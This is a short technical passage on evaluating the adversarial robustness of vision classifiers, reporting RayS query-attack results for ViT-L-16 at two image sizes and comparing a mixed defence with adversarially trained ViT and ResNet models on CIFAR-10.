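The number of queries should increase with image size. Under RayS with 10,000 queries, the 224-pixel ViT-L-16 kept 3.3% accuracy on ImageNet, while the 512-pixel version kept 25.9%. The larger image has more than five times as many pixel values to search, so some of the apparent robustness of large-image models may disappear with a longer search. A tester can check this by plotting accuracy against the number of queries.

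A mixed defence should also be compared with a single adversarially trained model. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples Supplemental Material*, a ViT-L-16 trained with FAT classified 33.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under Auto-PGD, and a ResNet-164 trained the same way classified 44.5% correctly. Both did better than the mixed pair, which averaged 26.0% under tuned SAGA at the same budget. However, the adversarially trained models were much less accurate on clean images, at 85.3% and 79.9%, compared with about 99% for the mixed pair.
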